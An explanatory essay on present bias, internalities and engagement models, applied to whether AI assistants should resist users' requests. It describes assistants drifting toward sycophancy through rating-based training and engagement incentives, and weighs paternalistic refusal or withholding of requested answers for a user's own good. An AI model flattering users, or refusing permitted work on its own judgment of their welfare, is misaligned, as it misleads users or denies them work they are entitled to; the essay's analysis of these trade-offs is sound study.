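# Present bias and internalities as grounds for AI assistants to resist user engagement

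## What present bias and internalities are, and what resisting engagement means

Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, which makes them reverse their earlier plans. Economists have long studied it in saving, smoking, dieting and exercise. It also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because an assistant can immediately provide something a person had meant to work for or do without.

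A student has a problem set due on Friday morning and an exam on the same material two weeks later. On Sunday, the student plans to work through the problems alone to prepare for the exam. By midnight on Thursday, half the problems remain, and the student asks an AI assistant for finished solutions. The assistant can produce them in seconds. The student will be pleased to have them but may regret it during the exam.

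Present bias is one explanation of what happened between Sunday and Thursday. On Sunday both the effort and the exam lay ahead, and the student judged the effort worthwhile. At midnight the effort is immediate while the exam is still two weeks off, so the effort weighs more than it did, although neither the problems nor the exam has changed. The Sunday choice expresses the student's long-run preference, which is what a person would choose in advance for a future moment. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a similar choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off when April 1 came. They base this on common experience, not data.

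Present bias differs from ordinary impatience. A person who discounts the future at a steady rate can care less about next year than about this year and still keep every plan. But *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) shows that steady discounting cannot account for much short-term impatience. Someone who cared one percent more about today than about tomorrow, and applied the same rate to every later day, would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a year from now, which nobody does. So if people discount noticeably over a day or a week, they must be giving extra weight to the present.

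The student may instead believe that reading a finished solution teaches as much as working one out. This is a misperception, a mistaken belief about what a choice will bring. It can occur without present bias. If the student had believed the same thing on Sunday, they would have planned to ask for the solutions from the start.

Either way, the result is an internality, a cost that a person's choice imposes on their later self and that they neglect when choosing. The word is modelled on externality, a cost that a choice imposes on someone else, such as smoke from a factory. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) describes internalities as "costs we impose on ourselves". The midnight request may involve both kinds of cost. It puts classmates at a disadvantage if the teacher grades on a curve, and borrowed solutions give the teacher a false picture of what the class understands.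 These effects on other people are reasons for an assistant to hold back, but only the internality gives a reason that concerns the student's own good.

Breaking the Sunday plan may also be sensible rather than a mistake. Perhaps the teacher dropped the topic from the exam on Wednesday, or the student has a fever, or already knows the method and needs sleep more than practice. The assistant could receive the same message, word for word, in all of these cases.

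### Where the ideas came from

People have observed since ancient times that they act against their own better judgement. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this observation from Plato and Aristotle to Adam Smith, who set shortsighted passions against a far-sighted spectator within the same person. The formal theory starts with Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, who imagined a person choosing the spending plan for future years that seems best today, while remaining free to reconsider it later. He concluded that the person will generally not keep to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens. This is because the weight people give a future pleasure can depend on how far away it is. That weight changes as time passes, and unless people discount at a constant rate, the plan that was best yesterday stops being best. Weight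 that depends on the date itself, such as the extra value of champagne on a birthday, stays the same as the day approaches.

Some people do not foresee their own present bias. They resolve to start a task next month, then do the same when next month comes. Others do foresee it, and Strotz argued that they can either make only plans they will actually follow or restrict their future choices. The later literature calls the first group naive and the second sophisticated. Ericson and Laibson also describe partly naive people, who know of their bias but underestimate it.

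A commitment device is a limit that a person sets in advance on their own later choices. Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus, who orders the crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Its everyday examples include Christmas Clubs (savings schemes that people joined despite poor returns) and Strotz's own choice to draw a nine-month salary over twelve months and forgo the interest. The student could do something similar on Sunday by instructing the assistant to withhold full solutions until Friday, though a naive student would see no need to. Strotz explained that such arrangements are not more common because people are unsure what they will want and what will happen to them, just as the student does not know on Sunday about Thursday's fever, and they will give something up to keep their options open.

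The version of present bias that economists now use most comes from Phelps and Pollak (1968), *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, which studied how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of later ones. In 1997, Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied their discounting scheme (the next section gives the formula) to conflict within a single person. Laibson's consumers foresee their own weakness and protect themselves by holding wealth in forms that are slow or costly to cash in, such as pensions and houses. More than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was of this kind. Laibson acknowledged that people have other reasons to own houses, and the figure does not show how many owners wanted the restraint. The model implies that easier access to their own money can leave people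 worse off, because the inconvenience had helped them to save. This carries over to assistants, which can give a student finished solutions at midnight, when the student would once have had to find a classmate who was awake and willing to share them.

O'Donoghue and Rabin supplied the term "present-biased preferences" in their 1999 article and separated activities whose burdens come first from those whose rewards come first. People put off the first kind and rush into the second. A naive person can keep putting off an unpleasant task, each time sincerely expecting to do it tomorrow. The midnight request has both features, since it avoids an immediate burden and brings immediate relief.

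Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because, they argue, "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. A person may have a good reason to choose impatiently, such as doubt that a promised reward will arrive. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn economists against finding present bias everywhere. Researchers confuse it with habit formation, among other things, in which use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. Someone who consults an assistant forty times a day could have a self-control problem, a habit, or a job in which the assistant is useful, and the count alone doesn't show which.

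The word internality comes from a separate line of research, on how animals and people choose between two sources of reward. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) introduced it for cases in which a person ignores or underweighs an effect of their own behaviour on themselves. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents a press. One key always brought the next turn two seconds sooner than the other. But the more often a person had used this quick key over the last ten presses, the longer the wait became after either key. Pressing only the quick key would earn about two-thirds as much as pressing only the slow one. None of the 17 found the best strategy, and 16 favoured the quick key.

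Nobody had told these people how the waits worked, so ignorance explains the result at least as well as weakness of will. This fits Herrnstein and colleagues' account, in which an internality can arise because people are unaware of a consequence, do not know how to respond to it, or discount it because it is delayed or obscure. Present bias falls under the third cause, so internality is a much broader concept. Telling people the facts should help with the other two causes. In the 1993 experiments it reduced the error, but even explicit instructions on how to earn the most did not eliminate it.

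### Why the question arises for AI assistants

Most software gives users what they select. The question of whether it should resist arises with assistants because of how developers train them. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then refine it with human feedback. Raters compare candidate responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when a rater can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or a program that runs, and badly when the consequences come later. A rater who reads the midnight exchange can see that the solutions are correct and well laid out, but can't see how the user will do on the exam.

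This can happen even if the rater is not present-biased, since someone else is taking the exam. The rater only has to judge the reply before its consequences appear. Anderson and colleagues give the case of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Any one comforting reply may be fine, but weeks of them can put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply will capture that delay. Anderson and colleagues add that commercial incentives push the same way, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, while companies rarely follow up to find out how users fared. Their position paper makes a good case for the direction of the pressure but does not measure its size. Besides preference ratings, developers train assistants with written rules of conduct and automatic checks of correctness, which can counter the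 tendency to please.

Recommendation systems had the same problem earlier. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that such systems learn from what people choose in the moment, not from what they wanted beforehand or think of the choice afterwards. In their example, Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something lighter. The watch list isn't necessarily right, since the lighter film may be the better choice after a long day. Morewedge and colleagues accept that behaviour sometimes reflects what people value, and that asking people what they want can't fully replace observing what they do.

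Engagement is how long and how often people use a system, as recorded by its operator. Immediate satisfaction is how much a user likes a response when they receive it, as shown by ratings or by the choice between responses. The two often rise together, but in the student's case they differ. Finished solutions would please the student and end the conversation within a minute, while a series of hints might annoy the student and keep them there for an hour. Time spent, whether long or short, is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant is serving someone. "Resisting engagement" here means any conduct by which an assistant forgoes immediate satisfaction or further use for the user's sake.

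### Five forms of resistance

The mildest form of resisting engagement is not soliciting further use. The assistant answers and stops. It does not add a closing question only to draw another message, or send a notification the next morning. The student still receives everything they asked for, and if the assistant has misjudged and the student wanted to go on, they can send another message.

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant, given because the user will like it. Withholding it takes away something the user enjoys but has not earned. Suppose the student shows the assistant an attempt with an error in the third step. Pointing out the error leaves the student less satisfied in the moment. To do so, the assistant needs to understand the mathematics, but it needs no theory of the student's self-control. The assistant can still be kind, and Anderson and colleagues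 insist on this difference between supporting a person and endorsing what the person believes.

When the assistant gives reminders or suggests stopping, it begins to act on a view of the user. It might mention Sunday's plan or the time. These are the gentlest kind of pushback, which means questioning, delaying or declining what the user asked for and citing the user's own good. The student can ignore them and lose only a few seconds, perhaps with some irritation. A nurse on night shifts who is told at three in the morning to get some sleep is interrupted in the same way but gets no benefit.

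Giving hints instead of the answer changes what the user receives. It may help the half-prepared student more than any reminder, because it restores the effort that the request was meant to avoid. It also does far more harm than a reminder when the assistant misjudges the user, as it would with the student who knows the method and needs to go to bed. If the student asks again, the assistant has only delayed the solution if it then provides it, but has in effect refused if it continues to give only hints.

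Outright refusal is the most intrusive form of resistance. The assistant declines to supply the solutions because it judges that the student is better off without them. (Refusing a request because it would endanger other people needs a different justification, based on externalities.) Even then, the student can turn to a rival assistant, in which case the refusal annoys the student without protecting them.

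How intrusive any of these is also depends on whether the user agreed to it. Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose a role for the assistant, from a concierge that does as asked to a coach that challenges them, and that the assistant briefly explain its pushback and let the user overrule it. A student who picks the coach on Sunday has set up a commitment device of sorts, but the right to overrule the coach weakens it. A student who can switch the coach off with one click can do so when tired at midnight, while making it impossible to switch off would hold the student to Sunday's choice even if they unexpectedly came down with a fever.

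An assistant that resists without such an agreement risks miscalibrated paternalism, which is intervention for a person's own good that misjudges whether they err, by how much, or what would help. The empirical question is therefore whether resistance prevents more harm to people who are neglecting their later selves than it causes to people who are not, given how well an assistant can tell them apart. The answer may differ for each of the five forms.

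## Models of a user whose choices and interests come apart

The harm that present bias can do through a single request has an upper limit, which follows from the formula economists use for present bias. As Ericson and Laibson write it, a person facing a choice adds up the pleasures and pains it will bring at each date, which economists call utility:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period from now, and so on. Delta (δ) represents steady impatience and reduces utility by the same proportion for each period of waiting. Beta (β) reduces all future utility by the same factor, whether it arrives tomorrow or in ten years. If β is 1, only steady discounting remains. Economists typically set δ close to 1 and β well below 1.

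People reverse their plans because β cancels out when they compare two future dates, but not when they compare the present with the future. On Sunday the student multiplies both Thursday's effort and the benefit of the exam by β, but on Thursday the student multiplies only the exam's benefit by β, so the effort weighs more heavily in the choice.

### A single request

Suppose δ is 1, so that present bias is the only reason a user weighs now and later differently. A request to an assistant brings a benefit b now and a harm c later. For the student, b is the relief of having the solutions and c is the harm to their exam performance from missing the practice. At midnight the student requests the solutions if b is greater than βc, although on Sunday they would have wanted to do so only if b was greater than c.

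If c is smaller than b, the student asks and is right to. If c is larger than b/β, even a present-biased student doesn't ask. The student asks and ends up worse off only when c lies between b and b/β. With b = 10, that range is 10 to 14.3 when β = 0.7, but only 10 to 10.5 when β = 0.95.

When b is 10, the loss on a harmful request, c − b, cannot exceed 4.3 if β is 0.7, or about 0.5 if β is 0.95. A user who makes a request with a b of 10 and a c of 50 must either have a β below 0.2 or not know what c will be. In this simple setting, a very harmful request is therefore a sign of misperception more than of weak self-control.

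The internality is the part of the later cost that the student neglects, (1 − β)c. It is not the same as the loss. With β = 0.7 and c = 12, the student neglects 3.6 and ends up 2 worse off. With c = 8, they neglect 2.4 but end up 2 better off, because the request was worth its full cost. So even if an assistant somehow knew a user's β exactly, it would still need to know b and c to decide whether to resist.

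*Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) applies the same model to potato chips, with the price added to the later cost, and shows who would accept some trouble now to protect themselves from a later choice. The student with c = 12, if sophisticated, foresees on Sunday that they will ask on Thursday and lose 2. That loss weighs 1.4 on Sunday (0.7 × 2), so they would accept up to 1.4 of immediate trouble to prevent it. A naive student with the same β expects not to ask and would accept none. A lack of interest in commitment devices is therefore poor evidence that a user has no self-control problem.

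These calculations measure the student's interest by what the student prefers on Sunday. In their 1999 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the "long-run perspective", meaning how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. Other economists dispute that standard, and the next section discusses their objections.

### How small losses add up

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that even a mild present bias matters because people buy potato chips for a day or a week at a time, never for a lifetime. Someone who decides each day how much to eat can overindulge every day, whereas someone who chose a whole year's consumption at once would overindulge only on the first day. People likewise decide to use assistants one request at a time.

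Suppose a user with β = 0.95 makes 300 harmful requests in a year, each with an immediate benefit of 10 and a later harm between 10 and about 10.5. The average net loss is about 0.26 per request, or about 79 over the year, which equals the benefit of about eight requests. That loss is not trivial, but it is less than 3 percent of the 3,000 in immediate benefits. Repetition alone does not raise this percentage, because it increases the benefits and the losses in proportion.

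When a task is unpleasant now and pays off later, however, a naive person can suffer severe losses from an arbitrarily small present bias, as O'Donoghue and Rabin proved in 1999. Suppose revising for an exam takes 10 units of effort, and each day of delay lowers the eventual payoff by 0.5. A student with β = 0.95 weighs revising today at 10 and revising tomorrow at 9.975, which is 0.95 times the sum of the effort and the lost half-unit. Tomorrow seems slightly better, so the naive student plans to start then. The next day, the same comparison leads to another delay. After thirty days the student has lost 15 units, more than the whole effort of revising, though each delay seemed to save 0.025.

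A sophisticated student is less likely to procrastinate, because they know that putting the work off today means putting it off tomorrow too. But the 1999 article also shows that foresight can hurt when the reward comes before the cost. A person who knows they will give in near the end has less reason to hold out the day before, and so less reason the day before that, until they give in at the start. A naive person holds out longer because they overestimate what waiting will bring. Making users aware of their weakness could therefore help them stop postponing work but also lead them to give in to treats sooner.

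### Why slight overuse costs little

Many decisions about using an assistant are about how long to continue rather than whether to start. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) model this kind of decision for smartphone apps in *Digital Addiction*. They replace β with a temptation term γ (gamma), the extra appeal per hour of use that people feel in the moment but would not have counted in advance. This gives predictions similar to those of the β formula and is easier to estimate for a single tempting good.

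Assume that demand is linear, so that each further minute is worth a little less to the user than the one before, by a constant amount. In advance, the user would choose to stop when another minute is worth exactly as much as the best other use of the time. In the moment they carry on until the value has fallen short of that by γ. The first surplus minute costs them almost nothing, since it is worth nearly as much as the alternative. The last one costs them the full γ. The average is half of γ, which gives

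loss = ½ × γ × overuse.

On a demand diagram, this loss is the area of a triangle. Overuse is proportional to the temptation, γ, so the loss grows with the square of γ. Allcott and colleagues put the temptation in their sample at $1.09 an hour and the resulting overuse, before any effect of habit, at about 24 minutes a day, which makes the loss about 22 cents a day. Half the temptation would produce 12 minutes of overuse and a loss of between 5 and 6 cents.

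The same reasoning applies to interventions. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that a small tax on potato chips greatly benefits people with self-control problems and does very little harm to people without them, who give up only the chips they barely wanted. Similarly, a reminder that leads an unbiased user to stop a minute early takes away a minute worth only slightly more than the alternative. A refusal would harm this user more because it also takes away the most valuable minutes.

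### Habit and projection bias

The triangle formula treats each day as separate and so leaves out habit formation. In the model of Allcott and colleagues a person carries a stock of past use, s, which changes from one three-week period to the next according to

s(next) = ρ(s + x),

where x is current use and ρ (rho) is the share of the stock that survives. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. In their estimates, one extra minute a day in one period leads directly to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after.

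If the temptation is constant, these after-effects accumulate. A lasting increase of one minute a day builds a habit that adds about 0.49 of a minute. That addition strengthens the habit and adds another 0.24, and so on, until the total increase is nearly two minutes. Temptation that would add 24 minutes a day without habit formation therefore adds about 48 with it.

This doubling is open to some doubt. It implies that the effect of a tool that blocks temptation should grow over time, as the old habit fades, but in the experiment behind the estimates, the effect shrank slightly over twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to such tools than to prices.

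Someone who foresees a habit and takes it into account can form it without making a mistake. The mistake arises with projection bias, which means choosing as if future tastes will resemble today's. Allcott and colleagues measure this bias on a scale from 0, for someone who takes full account of how the habit will change, to 1, for someone who ignores the change, and estimate it at about 0.9. Yet when asked to predict their later use, participants allowed for the habit quite accurately. They knew about the habit but behaved as if they did not, so telling them about it might change little.

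Whether projection bias increases overuse depends on how use today affects the user later. If relying on an assistant today makes it harder to work without one tomorrow, a user who overlooks this will rely on it too much. But if use builds skill that makes later use more rewarding, a user who overlooks that will use the assistant too little. Allcott and colleagues could not directly measure how past use affects well-being, so they did not attempt a full welfare calculation.

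### When longer sessions leave users worse off

An operator that wants its users to be happy usually sees only what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such an operator to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They leave the profit motive out of their model and examine what goes wrong when a well-meaning operator infers users' preferences from their behaviour.

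The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
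- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

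A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these items brings a net gain of v − W. The user can leave at that point unless the impulsive self is hooked. If it is, they stay until an item fails to hook it, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these brings nothing and costs W. The expected length T and net value S of a session are therefore

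T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to start a session. It foresees the unwanted part of the session and does not start if S would be negative.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens in this case as the operator makes the items more moreish and changes nothing else.

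| Chance p that an item hooks the user | Unwanted items | Session length T | Net value S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthens the session by about 70 percent but cuts its value to the user by about four-fifths. An operator that looked only at session length would count every increase in p as an improvement until p passed 5/6, when the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

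Quitting protects the user in this model only because the reflective self predicts the session correctly. Suppose p is really 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.8. They expect each session to be worth 1, but it is worth −4. A user who never learns this will keep coming back, so an operator cannot take continued visits as proof that users benefit.

Long sessions can be good for the user. If p stays at 0.2 and the items hold the reflective self's interest for longer, with q rising to about 0.89, the average session also lasts nine items but is worth 8.5, compared with 1 for the nine-item session at p = 0.8. An operator who sees only session length cannot tell these cases apart.

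A single change often makes items both more valuable and harder to leave. Suppose v rises along with p, so that v = 2 + p in the same example. The net value of a session rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero near p = 0.9. Sessions get longer throughout. Making an assistant warmer or wittier could have the same effect. Some added charm would serve users well, but the operator could not tell from its engagement data when it had added too much.

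Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement can be misleading even when users have no self-control problem. If the items that maximise engagement differ from those that are best for the user, the engaging items are either more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. With p at zero, five items worth 2 each bring a net value of 5, while ten items worth 1.3 each bring only 3. An assistant that spreads an answer over ten replies does this kind of harm. A commitment device would be the wrong remedy, because the harm doesn't come from a self-control problem.

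Engagement is a good guide to a user's interests when no available item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a limit on how much a user can lose under these conditions. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v stays within 0.1 of 2, and the best possible session lasts five items, maximising engagement reduces the user's value by at most about 1.1 from a best possible value of around 5. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

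An operator cannot tell from session length alone which kind of content it has. It can ask users after a session how worthwhile the session was. Among very long sessions, the longer ones are more worthwhile if q is greater than p and less worthwhile if p is greater than q. The operator can also count visitors, because longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest high moreishness. Or it can insert breaks and see who leaves.

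A break in this model is an item with no value and no pull, and it almost never satisfies someone who wants more. If one item in ten is a break, the net value rises from 1 to about 1.9 in the session with p = 0.8, where the user is stuck, but falls from 4.75 to about 4.2 in the session with p = 0.2, where the user is not. The calculation overstates the harm from a short reminder because it assumes that a break takes as long as a full item.

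The model fits video feeds better than it fits assistants. The user of an assistant normally has to write the next message, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that choosing the next item interrupts the impulsive self, but that previews of the options can draw it back in. If each suggestion has a 20 percent chance of doing so, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three will. Buttons with ready-made follow-up questions could therefore make an assistant more like a feed. The basic model also leaves out habit formation, so it cannot show how a user's p might rise over months of use.

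### Telling present bias from misperception and externality

In *Sin Taxes*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) list sources of internalities besides lapses of self-control, including limited attention and biased beliefs such as overconfidence. But harm alone does not show an internality. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) stress that a person may know the health risks of a drink and reasonably decide that the pleasure is worth them.

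Present bias and misperception can lead to the same choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that β in their model could equally represent excessive optimism about later costs. A student with β = 0.7 who knows that the later cost is 12 weighs it at 8.4, as does a student with no present bias who wrongly believes that the cost is 8.4. If the benefit is 10, both ask for the solutions.

The present-biased student would have decided on Sunday not to ask, but asks at midnight even when reminded that the cost is 12. The misinformed student would have decided on Sunday to ask, and stops asking once they learn the true cost. The table adds two students who each bear a cost of 8 from their own request. One student's request also imposes a cost of 4 on their classmates, while the other's imposes no cost on anyone else.

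| Reason for the request | Would they have chosen it in advance? | Do they still ask once they know the true cost to themselves? | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | No | Yes | A commitment device |
| Misperception | Yes | No | Information |
| Externality | Yes | Yes | A rule or a price that protects others |
| No mistake and no harm to others | Yes | Yes | Nothing needs to |

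The last two rows give the same answers. The test can show that a student is not acting against their own interest, but finding an externality requires looking at the classmates. The 2019 paper on sugary drinks shows that an externality and an internality both appear on a demand diagram as a gap between what people are willing to pay and what consumption is really worth, but when consumption falls, correcting an externality benefits other people and correcting an internality benefits the consumer.

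Mixed cases are harder. Suppose a student has β = 0.84 and also believes costs are 84 percent of their true size. If the true cost is 13, either learning it or deciding in advance is enough to stop the request. If it is 11, the student needs to do both, because they would still underestimate the cost when deciding in advance, and would still lack self-control at midnight even if they knew the true cost.

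The comparison with an earlier choice is fair only if circumstances stay the same. Ericson and Laibson build this condition into their definition of inconsistent preferences, which compares what a person wants in advance for a given situation with what they want once they are in it. In their example of a changed situation, a twisted ankle makes exercise a bad idea. Similarly, suppose a student would have said on Sunday that they wanted the solutions only if they had a fever. If they later have a fever and ask for the solutions, they have not reversed their earlier preference.

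Other causes can produce behavior that looks like present bias. Ericson and Laibson discuss people who misperceive lengths of time and so seem to discount the near future steeply. They compare this to an optical illusion. A person who discovers an illusion tries to correct for it and doesn't want to restrict their own choices. People who choose impatiently because they doubt a promised reward don't want to restrict their choices either, since a commitment device would only take away options they value.

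In other models that Ericson and Laibson review, commitment helps people who would have behaved well without it. A student may be sure to do the problems alone and still find it tiring to resist an assistant that could finish them in seconds. That student would be glad to have the option removed. A present-biased person in the β model wants a commitment only if it changes what they do. If both kinds of user exist, counting the choices a commitment device changes will understate its value.

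O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a way to use advance choice without knowing who has a self-control problem. The government taxes potato chips but lets anyone buy a tax exemption licence beforehand. If people know exactly how much they will enjoy the chips, a licence costing one cent is enough to separate the two groups. People who should eat the chips buy it, while people with a self-control problem, even naive ones, do not, because they plan to abstain and see no use for it. An assistant could similarly give only hints after midnight unless the user had asked in advance for full solutions.

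The scheme fails for a misinformed user, who would request the exemption on Sunday as readily as they request the solutions on Thursday. It can also fail because of projection bias. When people crave chips, they overestimate how much they will want them later and may buy a licence they would be better off without. They may also turn down a licence they will need if they decide when they have no craving. Finally, the scheme fails a student who sees no reason on Sunday to ask for the exemption and then comes down with a fever on Thursday.

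## Whether the long-run self should be the standard of a user's interest

In the earlier example, the student with β = 0.7, a relief of 10 and a harm of 12 plans on Sunday to do the problems but asks for the solutions at midnight on Thursday. The student knows the same facts and calculates correctly both times. To call the midnight request an error, someone has to decide that Sunday's weights are the right ones.

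### The case for the planner's view

Many economists use the long-run self as the standard. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) describe the usual approach, which treats δ as a person's true attitude to the future and any β below 1 as a bias. It therefore measures the person's welfare by the present-bias formula with β removed. Economists call this the long-run criterion, and it matches O'Donoghue and Rabin's "long-run perspective".

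One argument for using the long-run self as the standard is that the student would give the same answer about Thursday night on every day from Sunday to Wednesday, and a different one only on Thursday. But this is weak support, since Thursday is also the only one of those days on which the student has to do the work.

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, discusses "choice engines", systems that ask people about themselves and recommend what to choose, and hopes that AI versions will reduce internalities. He admits that the idea of present bias depends on a view about personal identity. If John today regards John next year as a different person, his indifference to next year's John may not be a mistake. Sunstein assumes, without arguing for it at length, that John is one person throughout and ought to add up the well-being of all his selves, with some discount because he might die and because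 money can earn interest.

Someone who accepts the premise can still doubt that the midnight request is a mistake. Perhaps the relief is worth 10 and the student gives too little weight to the exam, so the request leaves them 2 worse off. Or perhaps the relief is worth 14.3 and the student has no present bias but underestimated on Sunday how miserable the work would be at midnight, so the request leaves them 2.3 better off. In both cases, the student plans on Sunday to do the problems and then asks for the solutions on Thursday. Adding up well-being over time gives the right answer only if one knows how the student feels at each moment, and the choices alone do not reveal that.

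Ericson and Laibson, who do much to defend the study of present bias, still list the choice of a welfare criterion among the field's open questions. Sunstein warns that patience has costs and can be excessive. He also treats the choice of a standard as separate from how to enforce it. A choice engine could recommend an option, show the prompt "are you sure you want to?", or block the alternatives. Sunstein wants to leave people wide freedom of choice unless the internalities are large.

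### A standard that takes no side

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose to judge welfare by a person's choices without deciding which of the person's selves is right. Roughly, x is better than y if, in all the choice situations that count as valid, the person never chooses y when x is available. When choices conflict, the analyst accepts that there is no answer.

To apply this, the analyst has to separate the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the decision, such as its timing or which option is the default, that may sway the person but should not matter to someone choosing on their behalf. One test is to imagine handing the decision to someone else. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. After the handover, the student is no longer the one choosing at midnight, so that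 feature is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the person's real circumstances, and a fever would count the same way.

The table applies both standards to a healthy, well-informed student with β = 0.7 and a relief of 10.

| Harm at the exam | Choice on Sunday | Choice at midnight | Long-run criterion | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Ask | Ask | Asking is better | Asking is better |
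| 10 to 14.3 | Do the problems | Ask | Doing the problems is better | No verdict |
| Above 14.3 | Do the problems | Do the problems | Doing the problems is better | Doing the problems is better |

The other standard gives no verdict in exactly the range where present bias does harm by the long-run criterion. That range is narrow when β is close to 1, so the two standards almost always agree. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent, an analyst can ignore the inconsistencies and still come close to the right welfare judgement. The dispute over standards therefore matters most when present bias is strong.

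Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to set aside choices that people make when confused or manipulated. If the student asks for the solutions only because they believe that reading teaches as much as practising, an analyst can discard that choice and look at what the student does once informed. Discarding the midnight choice for lack of self-control is more contentious. Bernheim and Rangel point out that others would discard the Sunday choice instead, because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and overintellectualise it in advance. Bernheim and Rangel's refinements can justify the long-run criterion, but only with reasons beyond the choices themselves.

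Their standard still rules out some ways an assistant might increase engagement, such as spreading an answer over ten replies when the user would choose a single clear one both in advance and in the moment.

### Advance instructions and later regret

Suppose that on Sunday the student makes a plan and also tells the assistant to withhold the solutions until Friday. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, choosing which options to have later is just another choice made under Sunday's conditions, although it looks like stronger evidence of what the student really wants. When the student begs the assistant at midnight to lift the limit, that is also a choice, and it still conflicts with Sunday's.

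The instruction matters more because it gives the assistant permission than because it is evidence of the student's interest. An assistant that follows it is doing what the student asked, so it needs no theory of their welfare. But the permission covers only the situations the student had in mind, which may not include a fever. It also does not help the many users who may never set such a limit. The field experiments on social media are relevant to how many users do.

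Later regret is imperfect evidence of the student's interest. On exam day the student can look back at both choices, but the relief is two weeks old and only the harm is left. A student who suffered a harm of 8 in return for a relief of 10 came out ahead, but may regret the request as sincerely as one who suffered a harm of 12 for the same relief. Regret also depends on luck, such as whether the topic came up in the exam. Regret is better evidence when the student remembers how the night felt and would still choose differently next time. People can also regret having been too patient. In the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants expected about one person in six to say that they were patient and often regretted their decisions.

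### The objection to an inner rational agent

The long-run criterion is a special case of preference purification, the practice of working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating that as their real preference. In *Nudge*, for example, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have explained many of the shell's faults, but nobody has explained how the agent inside comes to have consistent preferences.

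One thought experiment tests whether correcting a person's errors would reveal his true preferences. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but no limits on knowledge, intelligence or willpower. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much the fruit would improve his health, but there may be no fact about how much pleasure is worth how much health. If reasoning leaves the matter open, he makes no error by following his inclination, and he too may take whatever is at the front. In that case, correcting all of Joe's errors does not reveal a true preference for cake or fruit.

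The argument also applies to the student. With perfect willpower, they could do whatever they judged best, but they would still have to decide how much a night's relief is worth compared with a few marks.

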